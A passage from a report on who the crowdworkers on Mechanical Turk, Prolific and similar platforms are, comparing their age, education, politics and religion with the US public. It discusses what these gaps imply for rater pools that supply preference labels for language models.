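The American share later recovered. In early 2016, 80 percent of respondents to Ipeirotis's continuing survey were in the United States and 16 percent were in India. Difallah and colleagues saw the American share drop sharply around May 2016. They believe Amazon had lifted a restriction on international enrollment dating from 2012. After its initial jump, the international share slowly fell back toward its old level.

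Difallah and colleagues consider their overall figure of 16 percent for Indian workers too high. Because they surveyed the same population for 28 months, they could estimate how likely each kind of worker was to take the survey. The odds of taking part were about 1.46 times as high for Indian workers, which suggests a true share of 10 to 14 percent. They found no such bias for sex or household income, and only a small one for age. The corrected figure is the better estimate of the Indian share of workers on the platform. The uncorrected figure might be closer to the Indian share of workers on a labeling task open to the whole world, if Indian workers were as keen on labeling as on surveys.

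Difallah and colleagues also estimated that half of the workers left every 404 days. If the departure rate is constant, the share of today's workers who remain after t days is

2^(−t / 404).

That gives 53 percent after one year, 29 percent after two and 15 percent after three. The platform's makeup could have stayed the same if newcomers resembled the people who left, but an old survey cannot show whether they did.

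The pandemic put many people out of work and kept others at home, so there was good reason to expect the Mechanical Turk workforce to change. According to CloudResearch, most of the demographic changes between 2016 and 2020 brought workers closer to the public, though age was an exception and education remained unrepresentative. Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Changes of MTurkers During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that workers during the pandemic made different choices from earlier workers in many economic experiments, even after accounting for demographic changes. If that holds for preference labels too, two pools of workers with the same ages and degrees could still label differently.

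### Sex and the hour of posting

From 2010 to 2020, workers remained younger than the public and less likely to live in high-income households, and most surveys that measured education found the same education skew. The sex ratio was less stable. Women were 72 percent of American workers in November 2008, 63 percent a year later and 60 percent in Berinsky and colleagues' survey. Hitlin found slightly more men than women in 2016, but Moss and Litman found that women made up 57 percent in 2020.

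Sex ratios varied widely between studies, even within the same two years. CloudResearch's *The New New Demographics on Mechanical Turk* covers 75 studies of American workers from 2013 and 2014, with 32,595 participants. Women averaged 47 percent, ranging from 30 percent in one study to 62 percent in another. The standard deviation across studies was 7.3 points, but chance alone would produce only about 2.4 points if every study had the average of about 435 participants. Some of the variation must therefore have come from what the studies offered or when they ran. An informal look at the data suggested that men were more likely to take tasks during working hours, but the company had not yet tested this properly.

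The time of day has a much clearer effect on workers' nationality. Difallah and colleagues found that Americans made up about 45 percent of respondents at 10:00 UTC, which is early morning in New York and mid-afternoon in India, and about 90 percent at midnight UTC. Popular tasks could fill within hours, so the workers on a batch open to all countries could have been mostly American or mostly foreign, depending on when the buyer posted it. The researchers found no comparable pattern by day of the week. *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* examines how samples vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the order in which workers arrive. An assessor can check for these effects only if the dataset records when each label came in.

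### Using the year of labeling

If the task was open to workers worldwide, a dataset from early 2010 may well have a third of its raters in India, while one from early 2016 probably has about four-fifths in the United States. The American share was lower just after May 2016. These are starting estimates, and posting times or a country field in the data should override them.

The year the labels were collected matters less for tasks limited to Americans. Whether the labels date from 2010 or 2020, the best guess is that the platform's workers were younger than the public and more likely to have degrees, and that few came from high-income households. The sex ratio is best left open unless the project recorded it.

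Anthropic's survey of its red-team raters offers a rough check on this method. Graduates were overrepresented, as the platform's profile would suggest, but the respondents were much older than expected. In Hitlin's survey, 41 percent of workers were under 30, whereas none of the red-team respondents were under 25 and 39 percent were 45 or over. They were still younger than the American adult population, just over half of which is 45 or over. Perhaps older workers were more willing to answer the survey, or the project attracted or retained more experienced people. An assessor can assume with some confidence that such a pool overrepresents graduates, but should allow a wide range for age.

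Rater demographics are hardest to estimate for labels from the last years before the 2026 closure. By the turnover formula, about 15 percent of the workers on the platform in 2020 would still have been there in 2023, and about 4 percent in 2025. A 2020 profile is a reasonable guess for labels from 2021, but for labels from 2025 it is safer to rely on it only for the direction of the age, education and income skews, and to get percentages from the raters themselves.

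## Comparing Mechanical Turk workers with the public on politics and religion

American workers on Mechanical Turk were more Democratic, more liberal and much less religious than the public. There are no results on party or religion for the InstructGPT and red-team raters, so the evidence comes from surveys of the whole platform, the most informative of which date from 2012 and 2013.

### Party and ideology in 2013

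Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016), in *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, put questions from the American National Election Studies to about 2,000 workers in June 2013 and compared their answers with those of people who had taken the 2012 election study on the web. Using the same questions matters because small changes in wording can change the answers. Comparing two web surveys also helps because people may answer differently online than they do to an interviewer in person.

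According to the paper's table, 46.1 percent of the workers and 36.1 percent of the benchmark sample were Democrats. (The paper's text gives slightly different benchmark figures.) Republicans made up 14.6 percent of the workers and 29.4 percent of the benchmark sample. The workers included about three Democrats for every Republican, while the benchmark sample had about five for every four. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about three points between samples this large.

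Republicans were half as common on the platform as in the benchmark sample, a larger skew than the excess of Democrats, who were about 1.3 times as common. A pool with an effective size of 30 raters would have four or five Republicans if it matched the platform, but many pools that size would have two or three by chance.

The workers averaged 3.3 on a 7-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and the benchmark sample averaged 4.2. The midpoint is 4, so the average worker was somewhat liberal and the average American very slightly conservative. The workers' answers on policy also leaned liberal.

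### The 2012 election

Richey and Taylor, in *How Representative Are Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, describe a quicker survey they ran on Election Day 2012. They paid workers five cents each to answer seven questions about gender, age, education, income, state, vote and ideology, and got answers from 565 workers across the United States in four hours for $28. Seventy-three percent had voted for Barack Obama, 15 percent for Mitt Romney and 12 percent for someone else. Nationally, Obama won by 51 percent to 47, and the other candidates together took less than 2 percent.

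The survey was crude, and some of its results look odd. Eighty-six percent of the workers said they had voted, when national turnout was around 60 percent. People often overstate whether they voted, but rarely by this much. A worker who commented on the post suggested that workers learn to say they intend to vote because some surveys eject people who say they don't. The 12 percent for other candidates is also high. Richey and Taylor thought it might reflect libertarian views, though careless clicking could produce it too. Carelessness can't explain Obama's lead, however, because people who click at random among three options give each about a third of their votes, which would have lowered Obama's share and raised Romney's.

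Other readers of the post suggested that the timing or the pay had put Republicans off. Ryan Enos wondered whether conservatives were less willing to take political surveys on a day when their candidate was losing. Another commenter joked that Democrats would take the survey for a nickel but Republicans wanted more. Adam Hughes then posted figures from his own experiment with 495 workers on October 4, a month before the election, for which he had paid 50 cents, ten times as much. The higher pay and different date made little difference. His sample was 45 percent Democrats and 14 percent Republicans, almost exactly what Levay and colleagues found the following June. Another 28 percent were independents who leaned Democratic, and 13 percent leaned Republican.

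| Survey | Date | Workers | Party or vote | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | October 2012 | 495 | Democrats 45%, Republicans 14% | 60% liberal; mean about 3.2 of 7 |
| Richey and Taylor | November 2012 | 565 | Obama 73%, Romney 15% | 61% liberal |
| Levay and colleagues | June 2013 | about 2,000 | Democrats 46.1%, Republicans 14.6% | Mean 3.3 of 7 |

Three surveys with different pay, dates and questions produced very similar results, so the overall picture is fairly secure for that period. The size of the ideological gap is less certain. Richey and Taylor compared 61 percent liberals in their sample with 25 percent in the exit polls, but exit polls offer only liberal, moderate and conservative, and many people who would choose "slightly liberal" on a longer scale may choose "moderate" on a shorter one. In Hughes's sample, 60 percent of workers chose a liberal option, but only 38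 percent did if we exclude the 22 percent who chose the mildest one. Levay and colleagues provide a better measure, a difference of 0.9 points with both groups on the same scale.

Two workers wrote that experienced people don't take five-cent surveys and that such jobs go to newcomers and part-timers. This objection is more troubling for anyone studying preference labels, because labeling projects often recruited experienced workers through approval records or the Master qualification. Richey replied that he had often posted five-cent jobs for Masters and had no trouble filling them. That shows some Masters accepted low pay, but it doesn't show their politics. None of these surveys reports party affiliation by experience, so the platform's figures are only a starting estimate for a screened pool.

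Adam Berinsky, who led the 2010 survey of 551 workers, thought such comparisons were irrelevant. In an experiment, researchers give each half of the participants a different version of a question and compare the responses. If the wording affects liberals and conservatives equally, researchers can still measure its effect correctly with a sample that has too many liberals. He argued that researchers should therefore ask whether the effect they are studying differs between groups, instead of fixating on who is in the sample.

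This is a good defense of experiments on Mechanical Turk but a weaker defense of preference labels. An experiment can cancel out its participants' shared opinions by comparing two halves of the sample, whereas a reward model learns directly from which answers raters prefer and by how much. If liberals and conservatives prefer different answers to a question about gun control, the proportion of each in the rater pool directly affects the answers' scores. Berinsky's reasoning still applies to prompts on which the two groups agree, which may well include most practical requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

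### What age and education explain

Levay and colleagues also examined how much of each gap came from traits that are easy to measure. They estimated each difference between the samples with and without controls for such traits. A linear version of this kind of regression looks like this:

answer = a + b × M + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

M is 1 for a Mechanical Turk worker and 0 for someone in the benchmark sample, and each x is a background trait such as age or education. Without the x terms, b is the difference between the two samples' averages, but adding them makes b the difference between workers and other Americans with the same measured traits. If b falls from 10 points to 4 when the x terms are added, the traits account for 60 percent of the gap.

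Most of the political gaps shrank substantially. Levay and colleagues concluded that the workers did not seem to differ from the public in fundamental ways that researchers couldn't measure. Much of the workers' liberalism was a composition effect, meaning that it arose because some groups were over- or underrepresented on the platform. For example, young Americans are more liberal than older ones, and the platform had many young workers.

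Attendance at religious services was the exception. Of the workers, 29.4 percent said they attended, compared with 54.9 percent of the benchmark sample, and the controls reduced this 25.5-point gap by only 12 percent, to about 22 points. Education could not explain much of the gap, because American graduates attend services about as often as other Americans. Workers were much less likely to attend even than other Americans who resembled them on the measured traits, although age should have explained some of the gap. This is within-group selection, in which the members of a group who join a platform differ from those who don't.

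The favorable result for politics is easy to misuse. A buyer who knows only the raters' ages and education can't expect to close the gaps as far as Levay and colleagues did, because their controls covered more than those two traits. The election-day survey allows a rough check. In the 2012 national exit poll, Obama won about 60 percent of voters under 30 and about half of those between 30 and 64. In Richey and Taylor's sample, 72 percent were under 30 and almost everyone else was under 65. An electorate of those ages would have given Obama about

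0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 49 ≈ 57 percent.

Obama's actual share in the sample was 73 percent, so age explains about 6 of the 22 points by which it exceeded his national share. Education explains almost none of the gap, since graduates and other voters split nearly the same way in 2012. Only 34 percent of the sample were women, and women favored Obama, so correcting the sex ratio would have widened the gap. Weighting these workers by age and education would probably have removed about a quarter of their lean toward Obama.

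Weighting is also unreliable when a group is nearly absent from the sample. The sample had only two people aged 65 or over, while Richey and Taylor put that group at 13 percent nationally. To correct the age distribution, a researcher would have to give those two people 13 percent of the total weight, as much as 73 average respondents. If one of the two were a libertarian, the weighted estimate would be that half of Americans aged 65 or over are libertarians.

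The developer can correct for raters' religion the same way, but only if it has asked them about religion and linked their answers to their labels. To match the benchmark on attendance, it would give each rater who attends services a weight of 54.9/29.4, or about 1.9, and everyone else a weight of 45.1/70.6, or about 0.6. In a pool of 30 equally productive raters, about nine would attend services, and each would count almost three times as much as each of the others. That's tolerable, though the result would depend heavily on those nine people.

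### Religion

Lewis, Djupe and colleagues (2015), in *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, call religion the most glaring demographic difference between Mechanical Turk workers and the US population. They compared five samples of workers with a group of students and with the 2012 General Social Survey. All five Mechanical Turk samples had too many secular people and too few Catholics and evangelical Protestants. Because the skew appeared in every sample, one unusual recruitment notice is unlikely to have caused it.

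Grant (2015) reports that 21 percent of Americans in the 2014 General Social Survey had no religious preference, about one point more than in 2012. The share of secular people was even higher among Mechanical Turk workers. Levay and colleagues also found more atheists and agnostics among workers than in their benchmark sample.

The two papers seem to disagree about Catholics and Protestants, because Levay and colleagues' figures don't show the same shortage. The likely reason is how the election study asks about religion. DeBell (2014) describes the questions in *Religion Coding Report for the ANES 2012 Time Series*. Respondents first say whether they ever attend religious services, apart from occasional weddings, baptisms or funerals. Attenders then say whether the congregation they usually go to is Protestant, Catholic, Jewish or other. Non-attenders instead say whether they still feel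 they belong to a church or denomination, and only those who say yes go on to name a religion.

If Levay and colleagues' denominational percentages come from the place-of-worship question, they describe only people who attend services. Suppose a quarter of attenders were Catholic in both samples. A table of attenders would show no difference, but Catholic attenders would make up 7 percent of all workers (a quarter of 29.4) and 14 percent of the benchmark sample (a quarter of 54.9). Both papers could then be right, and Lewis and colleagues' figure would be the relevant one for a rater pool, which includes people who never go to church.

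The studies also differ in how they group Protestants. Lewis and colleagues found a shortage of evangelical Protestants, while the election study's basic question puts all Protestants together. A platform with few Southern Baptists and many Episcopalians could have about the right share of Protestants overall. The election study does separate mainline, evangelical and Black Protestants in its summary of respondents' religion, but only after follow-up questions about the particular church. An assessor therefore can't tell from the "Protestant" share in a rater survey whether evangelicals are well represented.

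The attendance benchmark has its own errors. DeBell writes that most evidence points to substantial over-reporting on questions like the election study's. If the public exaggerates more than the workers do, the true gap is smaller than 25 points. That's possible, since people who regard themselves as religious have more reason to exaggerate. DeBell also warns that Muslims and other non-Christians may answer "no" to a question about a "church or denomination", which would misclassify them as not religious.

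Errors in the other direction could come from who answers web surveys. Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) found in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* that when the General Social Survey stopped interviewing people face to face, its response rate fell to 17 percent and very religious people were especially likely to be missing. Levay and colleagues' benchmark was also a web sample. If it missed religious people in the same way, their figures understate both how observant the country was and the gap with Mechanical Turk. Lewis and colleagues compared their samples with General Social Survey data from before the switch, so their main finding doesn't depend on a web benchmark.

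In the United States, frequent churchgoers are more likely to be Republican, so a pool with more of them would usually have more Republicans too. But Black Protestants are mostly Democrats, and many secular people are conservative about taxes. So a politically balanced pool could still have few raters who would object to an answer that treats prayer as a relaxation technique.

### Whether workers resemble others who share their politics

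Correcting a pool's political balance helps only if the conservatives in it think like other conservatives. Some critics of Mechanical Turk doubted this, arguing that conservatives were so rare on the platform that those who joined must be unusual. For example, if a taste for novelty makes people both more liberal and more willing to try an online marketplace, the conservatives who sign up will tend to like novelty more than most conservatives do. Giving each of them a larger weight would not make the pool representative of conservatives in general.

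In *Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?*, Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) tested whether the platform attracts unusual conservatives. They compared how political ideology related to personality and values in a large sample of workers and in two national samples, one interviewed face to face and the other surveyed online. Psychologists have long found, for example, that liberals tend to score higher on openness to experience and conservatives on conscientiousness. If the platform's conservatives were unusual, relationships like these should have been weaker or different among the workers.

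The three samples gave substantively the same results, and the relationships varied only slightly in strength. Liberals and conservatives on Mechanical Turk differed in much the same ways as liberals and conservatives elsewhere, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to give more weight to a pool's conservative raters.

The exception was among liberals, who held more characteristically liberal values and attitudes on Mechanical Turk than in the national samples. Two samples can show the same relationship even when the people in one of them are further from the center. Suppose that liberals in the public average 60 on some scale of liberal values and everyone else averages 40, while liberals on the platform average 66 and everyone else there 40. In both cases liberals score higher. If liberals are 30 percent of the public and a researcher weights the platform's liberals down to 30 percent,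 the platform's average will be

0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 40 = 47.8,

compared with 46 for the public. The researcher has removed the composition effect, but within-group selection still leaves the average almost 2 points too high.

Lewis and colleagues found something similar for religion. They compared workers with the general population on how religious those who identified with a religion were, and on how religiosity related to party. There were many similarities and a few important differences. Religious workers were scarce, but they were not completely different from religious people in the public. Giving them more weight is therefore a sensible but imperfect correction.

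Neither paper tested preference labels. Two conservatives with the same personality scores could still disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss a conspiracy theory, perhaps because one of them spends all day online and has seen hundreds of such refusals. People with similar values are more likely to give similar labels when the choice depends on those values. Their values are a much weaker guide to their tastes in length, tone or formatting, which affect many comparisons and have no obvious link to politics.

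### Using the 2012 and 2013 figures for later labels

All these figures are old. Anthropic and OpenAI collected the labels for their best-documented early projects between about 2019 and 2022, and most of the people who answered a survey in June 2013 had left by then. Difallah and colleagues' turnover estimate implies that about 0.5 percent of the 2013 workforce remained at the end of 2021. The true share was probably higher, because some workers stay for many years. Even so, an assessor who uses the 2013 party figures is assuming that newcomers resembled the people they replaced.

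There is some reason to think the political and religious differences between workers and the public persisted, at least until the pandemic. The platform's workers remained young and well educated, and it kept offering the same kind of work for low pay. American graduates also moved toward the Democrats after 2012, so the platform could have become more Democratic even if it kept attracting the same surplus of graduates.

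The pandemic, by contrast, probably reduced the political skew by bringing in a more representative group of workers. Arechar and Rand (2021), in *Turking in the Time of COVID*, found that people who joined the pool of survey participants on Mechanical Turk after the pandemic began were more diverse and representative than earlier workers, but less attentive. CloudResearch's figures for 2020 show a similar pattern. The effect on preference labels would be limited, though, if projects admitted only workers with long approval records, because most newcomers didn't have them yet.

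The share of the public with no religion also grew. Jenkins (2019) reports that it had reached 23.1 percent in the General Social Survey, up from 21.6 percent in 2016. If the share of secular workers on the platform had stayed the same since 2012, the platform's secular skew would have shrunk by about 3 points. Benchmarks from the pandemic years are less reliable because the survey's move to the web made the country look less religious than it was. A developer who used one of them could mistake a secular rater pool for a nearly typical one.

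A language model may have produced some of the labels from Mechanical Turk's last few years. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which as many as 46 percent of workers used AI models to complete their tasks. The workers were summarizing research abstracts, which is slow and easy to hand to a chatbot. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort, so workers may have used AI less often for preference labeling. But if a worker did ask a model to choose, the label would reflect the model's choice, regardless of the worker's party or religion.

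No equally detailed comparison with the election study exists for the years just before the platform closed, though a later study of nine online platforms gives more recent evidence on how opt-in samples differ from the public. The American surveys also do not help with workers in other countries. For example, the share of Republicans among Indian workers is not a meaningful number. An assessor would have to separate labels by country before using any of these figures for tasks open to workers worldwide.

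For American raters in 2012 or 2013, a reasonable starting estimate is about three Democrats per Republican and a religious attendance rate of around 30 percent. Raters from 2020 to 2022 probably differed from the public in the same direction, but their party ratio could plausibly be anywhere from near the national one to more than three to one. The religious skew is the safer assumption because it was large to begin with and age, education and the other measured traits explained so little of it. Even if the workforce became more like the public on those traits, that would not have added many churchgoers.

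## Comparing Prolific, Upwork and other current platforms with the public

Many researchers had moved to Prolific years before Mechanical Turk closed. In *Replication*, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) reviewed 26 papers from 2021 that surveyed the public about online privacy and security, and found that Prolific was about twice as common a source of participants as Mechanical Turk. Prolific's members differ from the public in many of the same ways as Mechanical Turk's workers did, but Prolific also sells quota samples, which remove only some of these differences.

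### Who joins Prolific

Prolific launched in 2014 as a recruiting service for academic research. According to *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women*, Prolific found its first members through social media, flyers on university campuses and payments for referring friends, and later members mostly heard about it by word of mouth. Students and graduates tend to tell other students and graduates, so it is unsurprising that the pool is young and well educated.

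The American pool was younger and more educated than the public in February 2022, when Tang and colleagues paid for 800 responses with equal numbers of men and women and no other quotas. Forty-five percent of the participants were under 30 and only 2 percent were 65 or over, though each group made up about 20 percent of the public. Fifty-two percent had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the public. The survey filled up in two and a half hours, so it may also have favored people who check the site often.

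Without intervention, the sample would have been mostly female, because Prolific had more than twice as many American women as men at the time. The likely cause was a July 2021 TikTok video in which a blogger whose followers were mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to make money. Enough of them joined to distort the pool. Three months before the video, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) had recruited 202 Americans on Prolific for *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*. They mention quotas for age but none for sex, and 52 percent of their participants were women. Their sample was older than the pool as a whole, so the comparison is imperfect, but the change is large.

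It's less clear how long the imbalance lasted. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) used 75 Prolific members in December 2023, of whom 49 percent were men and 49 percent were women. A pool with two women for every man would rarely produce an even split by chance, so either the imbalance had faded or the researchers had asked for equal numbers. The participants still skewed young, with 65 percent aged 40 or under, compared with 39 percent in the census figures.

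The month in which preference labels were collected can therefore matter. A labeling task without a quota for sex could have drawn a rater pool that was evenly split in spring 2021 but two-thirds women that autumn. Readers can't tell which pool was used if the dataset's card says only "Prolific, 2021".

The number of members who fit a project's requirements is more useful than the size of the whole pool. Prolific shows researchers how many matching members have been active in the past 90 days. Early in 2022 it listed 1,231 transgender people and 294 Indigenous people. Tang and colleagues opened surveys to each group for eight days and got responses from 197 of the transgender members (about 16 percent) and 79 of the Indigenous members (about 27 percent). A project can recruit raters from small groups this way, but it may soon run out of new ones.

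### What the "representative sample" option matches

Prolific charges more for a sample that matches the census on a few traits. In 2022 the American version set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and by 2024 Prolific also offered quotas for political affiliation. These quotas don't cover education, income, religion or experience with technology, so a sample can still differ from the public on those traits.

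Tang and colleagues also used this option to buy a sample of 800, and they bought another 800 responses from Mechanical Turk. The table compares all three with the public, as measured by Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel after weighting.

| | US public | Prolific, representative option | Prolific, quota for sex only | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 20% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
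| Aged 30 to 49 | 33% | 34% | 43% | 66% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 26% | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Aged 65 or over | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| High school or less | 38% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| College degree | 30% | 53% | 52% | 66% |
| Black | 12% | 13% | 4% | 13% |
| Asian | 4% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Women | 52% | 51% | 50% | 32% |

Prolific's representative sample option mostly met its demographic targets, though the sample still had too few people over 65. It had no effect on the education skew, and people with no more than a high school education were a third as common in both Prolific samples as in the public. The representative sample took 49 hours to fill, about 20 times as long as the other sample, presumably because it took time to recruit enough of Prolific's few older members. It cost $2,784 instead of $1,600.

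British samples also overrepresent people with degrees. The loneliness study was meant to recruit 500 British adults who matched the population on age and gender. Of the 498 who completed it, 289 (58 percent) had at least a bachelor's degree. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about a third of people aged 16 and over had a degree or a comparable qualification.

Some projects choose their own quotas. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which describes a way to align language models with public opinion, used a Prolific sample matched to American adults on gender, age and party. Among the published examples, this is the closest to a politically balanced rater pool, but it still differed from the public in other ways. It had fewer Protestants (31 percent compared with 46 percent of the public), fewer Catholics (17 percent compared with 21) and fewer Hispanic people (6 percent compared with 19).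 It also had more low earners and fewer high earners, and participants were more optimistic about AI. Balancing a sample by party is therefore unlikely to balance it by religion.

Balancing a sample by ideology doesn't guarantee that it is balanced by party. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) recruited roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and of men and women, for a study with 3,868 participants. The sample was still more educated than the public, with larger shares of both Republicans and Democrats and a smaller share of independents.

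A developer could set an education quota by posting separate tasks for Prolific members with and without degrees, but on some subjects the members without degrees differ from other people without degrees.

### Party and ideology on six platforms

Cohen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of Prolific's politics with the public's. In spring and early summer 2021, they surveyed 1,758 Americans from six platforms, using the party and ideology questions from the American National Election Studies. Three were crowdsourcing sites where people choose their own tasks: Prolific, Mechanical Turk and a filtered version of Mechanical Turk run by CloudResearch. The other three, Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics Panels, send surveys to members of market-research panels.

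The researchers compared these participants with respondents to the 2020 election study, holding education constant and estimating each difference at age 48. Participants from all three crowdsourcing sites were more liberal than the public and more likely to be Democrats. The panel members also leaned Democratic (only marginally on Qualtrics) but were not reliably more liberal. They were about a third of a point more conservative than the crowdsourced participants on the seven-point ideology scale.

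Because the comparison accounts for age and education, the liberal lean on Prolific can't just be the result of having many young graduates. Either some other trait explains it, such as religion or living in a city, or the platform attracts the more liberal members of each age and education group. Levay and colleagues' 2013 study explained most of Mechanical Turk's political gap, but it used a longer list of background traits.

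Cohen and colleagues found no political differences among the three crowdsourcing sites, but they sampled around 200 people or fewer from each, so they could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point on the ideology scale. Still, if a Prolific dataset doesn't record its raters' politics, a reasonable first guess is that they skew in the same direction as Mechanical Turk's workers. The old ratio of three Democrats to one Republican is too specific to apply to Prolific, because it predates the platform.

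Age was also related to political views within each platform. On Prolific, each additional year of age was associated with a score about 0.03 points more conservative, or 1.2 points between ages 30 and 70. An age quota will therefore bring in some conservatives even if participants aren't screened for their politics.

### The trade-off between typical and careful participants

Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of platforms in *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*. Between June 2022 and November 2023, 13,053 people took the same survey, about 1,450 per sample. Prolific and CloudResearch Connect each supplied two samples, one with demographic quotas and one without. The other five were Lucid, the survey panel Forthright, unfiltered Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch's filtered version of Mechanical Turk, and CRSTAL. The platform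 results below come from a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website.

The researchers measured how representative a sample was by adding up the absolute differences in traits and opinions between it and the 2020 election study, much as Pew had averaged its samples' errors.

Lucid and Forthright, which both rely on demographic quotas, came closest to the election study. Lucid asks everyone who passes through for basic demographic information, which lets researchers fill quotas that match the census (Coppock and McClellan, 2019). The two suppliers were also the closest on attitudes, which the quotas do not cover. Demographic quotas, or something else these suppliers have in common, therefore seem to bring in people with more typical opinions.

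Every sample was further from the benchmark for Republicans than for other people, especially on gun control, so adding Republicans to a pool may not fix its skew. This seems to conflict with Clifford and colleagues' earlier result that conservatives on Mechanical Turk had much the same personalities and values as conservatives elsewhere. Both could be true, since people with similar values can disagree about gun laws, and the two studies are almost a decade apart. The newer study is more relevant to labels on contested political questions because it measured opinions on policy.

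The most representative samples were often not the most careful. The researchers scored each sample's "response validity" on attentiveness, effort, honesty, speeding and dropping out. Both Prolific samples, both Connect samples and CRSTAL scored high. Forthright and the filtered Mechanical Turk sample were in the middle, and Lucid and unfiltered Mechanical Turk were at the bottom. Unfiltered Mechanical Turk did badly on almost everything, so better representativeness did not offset its low validity.

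Phone use may explain part of the pattern. About 70 percent of Lucid and Forthright participants answered on a mobile device, compared with less than 10 percent elsewhere. Someone answering on a phone while waiting in a queue may be a more typical American than someone who sits down at a computer to do studies, but will probably read less carefully. The participants who took the most studies were also concentrated in the less representative samples.

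Cohen and colleagues found a similar difference in 2021. Among people of the same age and education, panel members did worse than crowdsourced participants on vocabulary, memory, processing speed and sustained attention. They could not tell whether the panel members were less able or just less willing to concentrate.

Buyers of preference labels have a good reason to choose platforms with careful raters. A rater may have to spot a mistake in one of two long answers, which is hard to do on a phone. Raters who click at random pull every result toward an even split, but collecting more labels can make up for much of this. More labels from the same pool won't correct a skew in who the raters are, which pulls results toward the preferences of overrepresented groups.

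### Attention checks and weights

Stagnaro and colleagues found that screening respondents with two attention checks near the start of the survey raised the average validity score from 0.771 to 0.822 without making the samples appreciably less representative. The weakest samples improved the most. Stricter screening carried more risk of making samples less representative, especially on Lucid, where removing everyone who failed several checks began to change the sample's makeup.

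Attention checks may be of little use on Prolific. About 8 percent of Tang and colleagues' Prolific participants failed a question that told them which answer to select, but removing them didn't bring the sample closer to the public. Less than 1 percent failed to give a sensible definition of "digital privacy" in their own words, compared with 39 percent of Mechanical Turk participants. These results fit Stagnaro and colleagues' finding, since removing careless participants does little to improve a sample that has few of them.

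The difficulty of the attention check matters too. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* lost 23 percent of its eligible Prolific participants at an attention check, even though it admitted only people with at least 20 earlier submissions and a 95 percent approval rate. Removing almost a quarter of a sample could easily change its mix of ages or education levels. Comparing the rater pool before and after such a filter would show whether it did.

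Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether weighting could correct for unrepresentative samples. They repeated a well-known experiment in which some people give their opinion of government spending on "welfare" and others of spending on "the poor". Americans are much more supportive when the question mentions the poor, and this difference appeared in all nine samples. In samples that didn't match the public, weighting recovered the right average effect, even on unfiltered Mechanical Turk.

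But the effect also varies by party, race and age, and this variation appeared only in the more representative samples. Weighting the other samples did not recover it. If people from different groups who join a platform are more alike than those groups are nationally, the sample will hide a real disagreement between the groups, whatever weights the researcher uses.

The same limit would apply to a preference dataset. If Republicans and Democrats on Prolific choose the same answers, a developer can't conclude from the labels alone that the party balance of its raters doesn't matter. The two parties might also agree in the country as a whole, or the raters might be unusually similar because they are all graduates who spend their evenings taking online studies.

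A second experiment described the same medical choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The wording had a similar effect in every sample, with no differences between demographic groups, so some judgments are much less sensitive to the choice of platform than others.

### Which questions Prolific gets right

Tang and colleagues' survey shows how much the comparison depends on the subject. They reused 30 questions about privacy and security, with the same wording and order, from a survey Pew gave to 4,272 randomly recruited adults in June 2019. Some questions tested knowledge, such as what it means when a website uses cookies. Others covered personal experiences, social media use, trust in companies, and what privacy rights people should have.

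They measured the difference between two sets of answers by total variation distance. If p is the share of one sample that gave a particular answer and q the share of the other, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃| + …)

On the first knowledge question, 62.6 percent of the public answered correctly, 9.3 percent incorrectly and 28.2 percent weren't sure. In the Prolific sample with a quota for sex only, the figures were 86.6, 2.8 and 10.6 percent. The distance is therefore

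½ × (0.240 + 0.065 + 0.176) = 0.24,

which means that about a quarter of one sample would have to change their answers to match the other. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a distance of around 0.03 on a question with four options.

| Average distance from the public | Prolific, representative option | Prolific, quota for sex only | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk, filtered and weighted |
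|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies and other perceptions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Beliefs about privacy rights | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Experiences | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Behavior, mostly social media use | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| All 30 questions | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Prolific participants matched the public well on opinions and experiences but poorly on knowledge and behavior. In the representative sample, Instagram use was 26 points higher than in the public, Twitter use 36 points, and use of other social networks 44 points. Some participants may have claimed to use sites they didn't, to avoid being screened out of the survey. Changes in the public's use since 2019 can't explain much of the gap, because Pew found nearly the same rates in 2021.

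The distances don't show the direction of a difference, which matters a lot for knowledge. Prolific members were more likely than the public to know the right answer. Mechanical Turk workers were more likely than the public to give a wrong answer instead of admitting they weren't sure. So two rater pools could be equally far from the public on a technical subject, and one would catch a chatbot's mistakes while the other approved of them.

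Knowledgeable raters help a developer who wants correct labels, but they are a worse guide to which explanation an ordinary user would find clear. Someone who already knows what a browser cookie is may prefer the shorter answer.

The representative option made little difference to the answers. Across all 30 questions, it reduced the average distance only from 0.14 to 0.13, and Tang and colleagues concluded that the cheaper sample is good enough for most privacy studies. This is probably true for subjects on which young and old people think alike, but less so for others.

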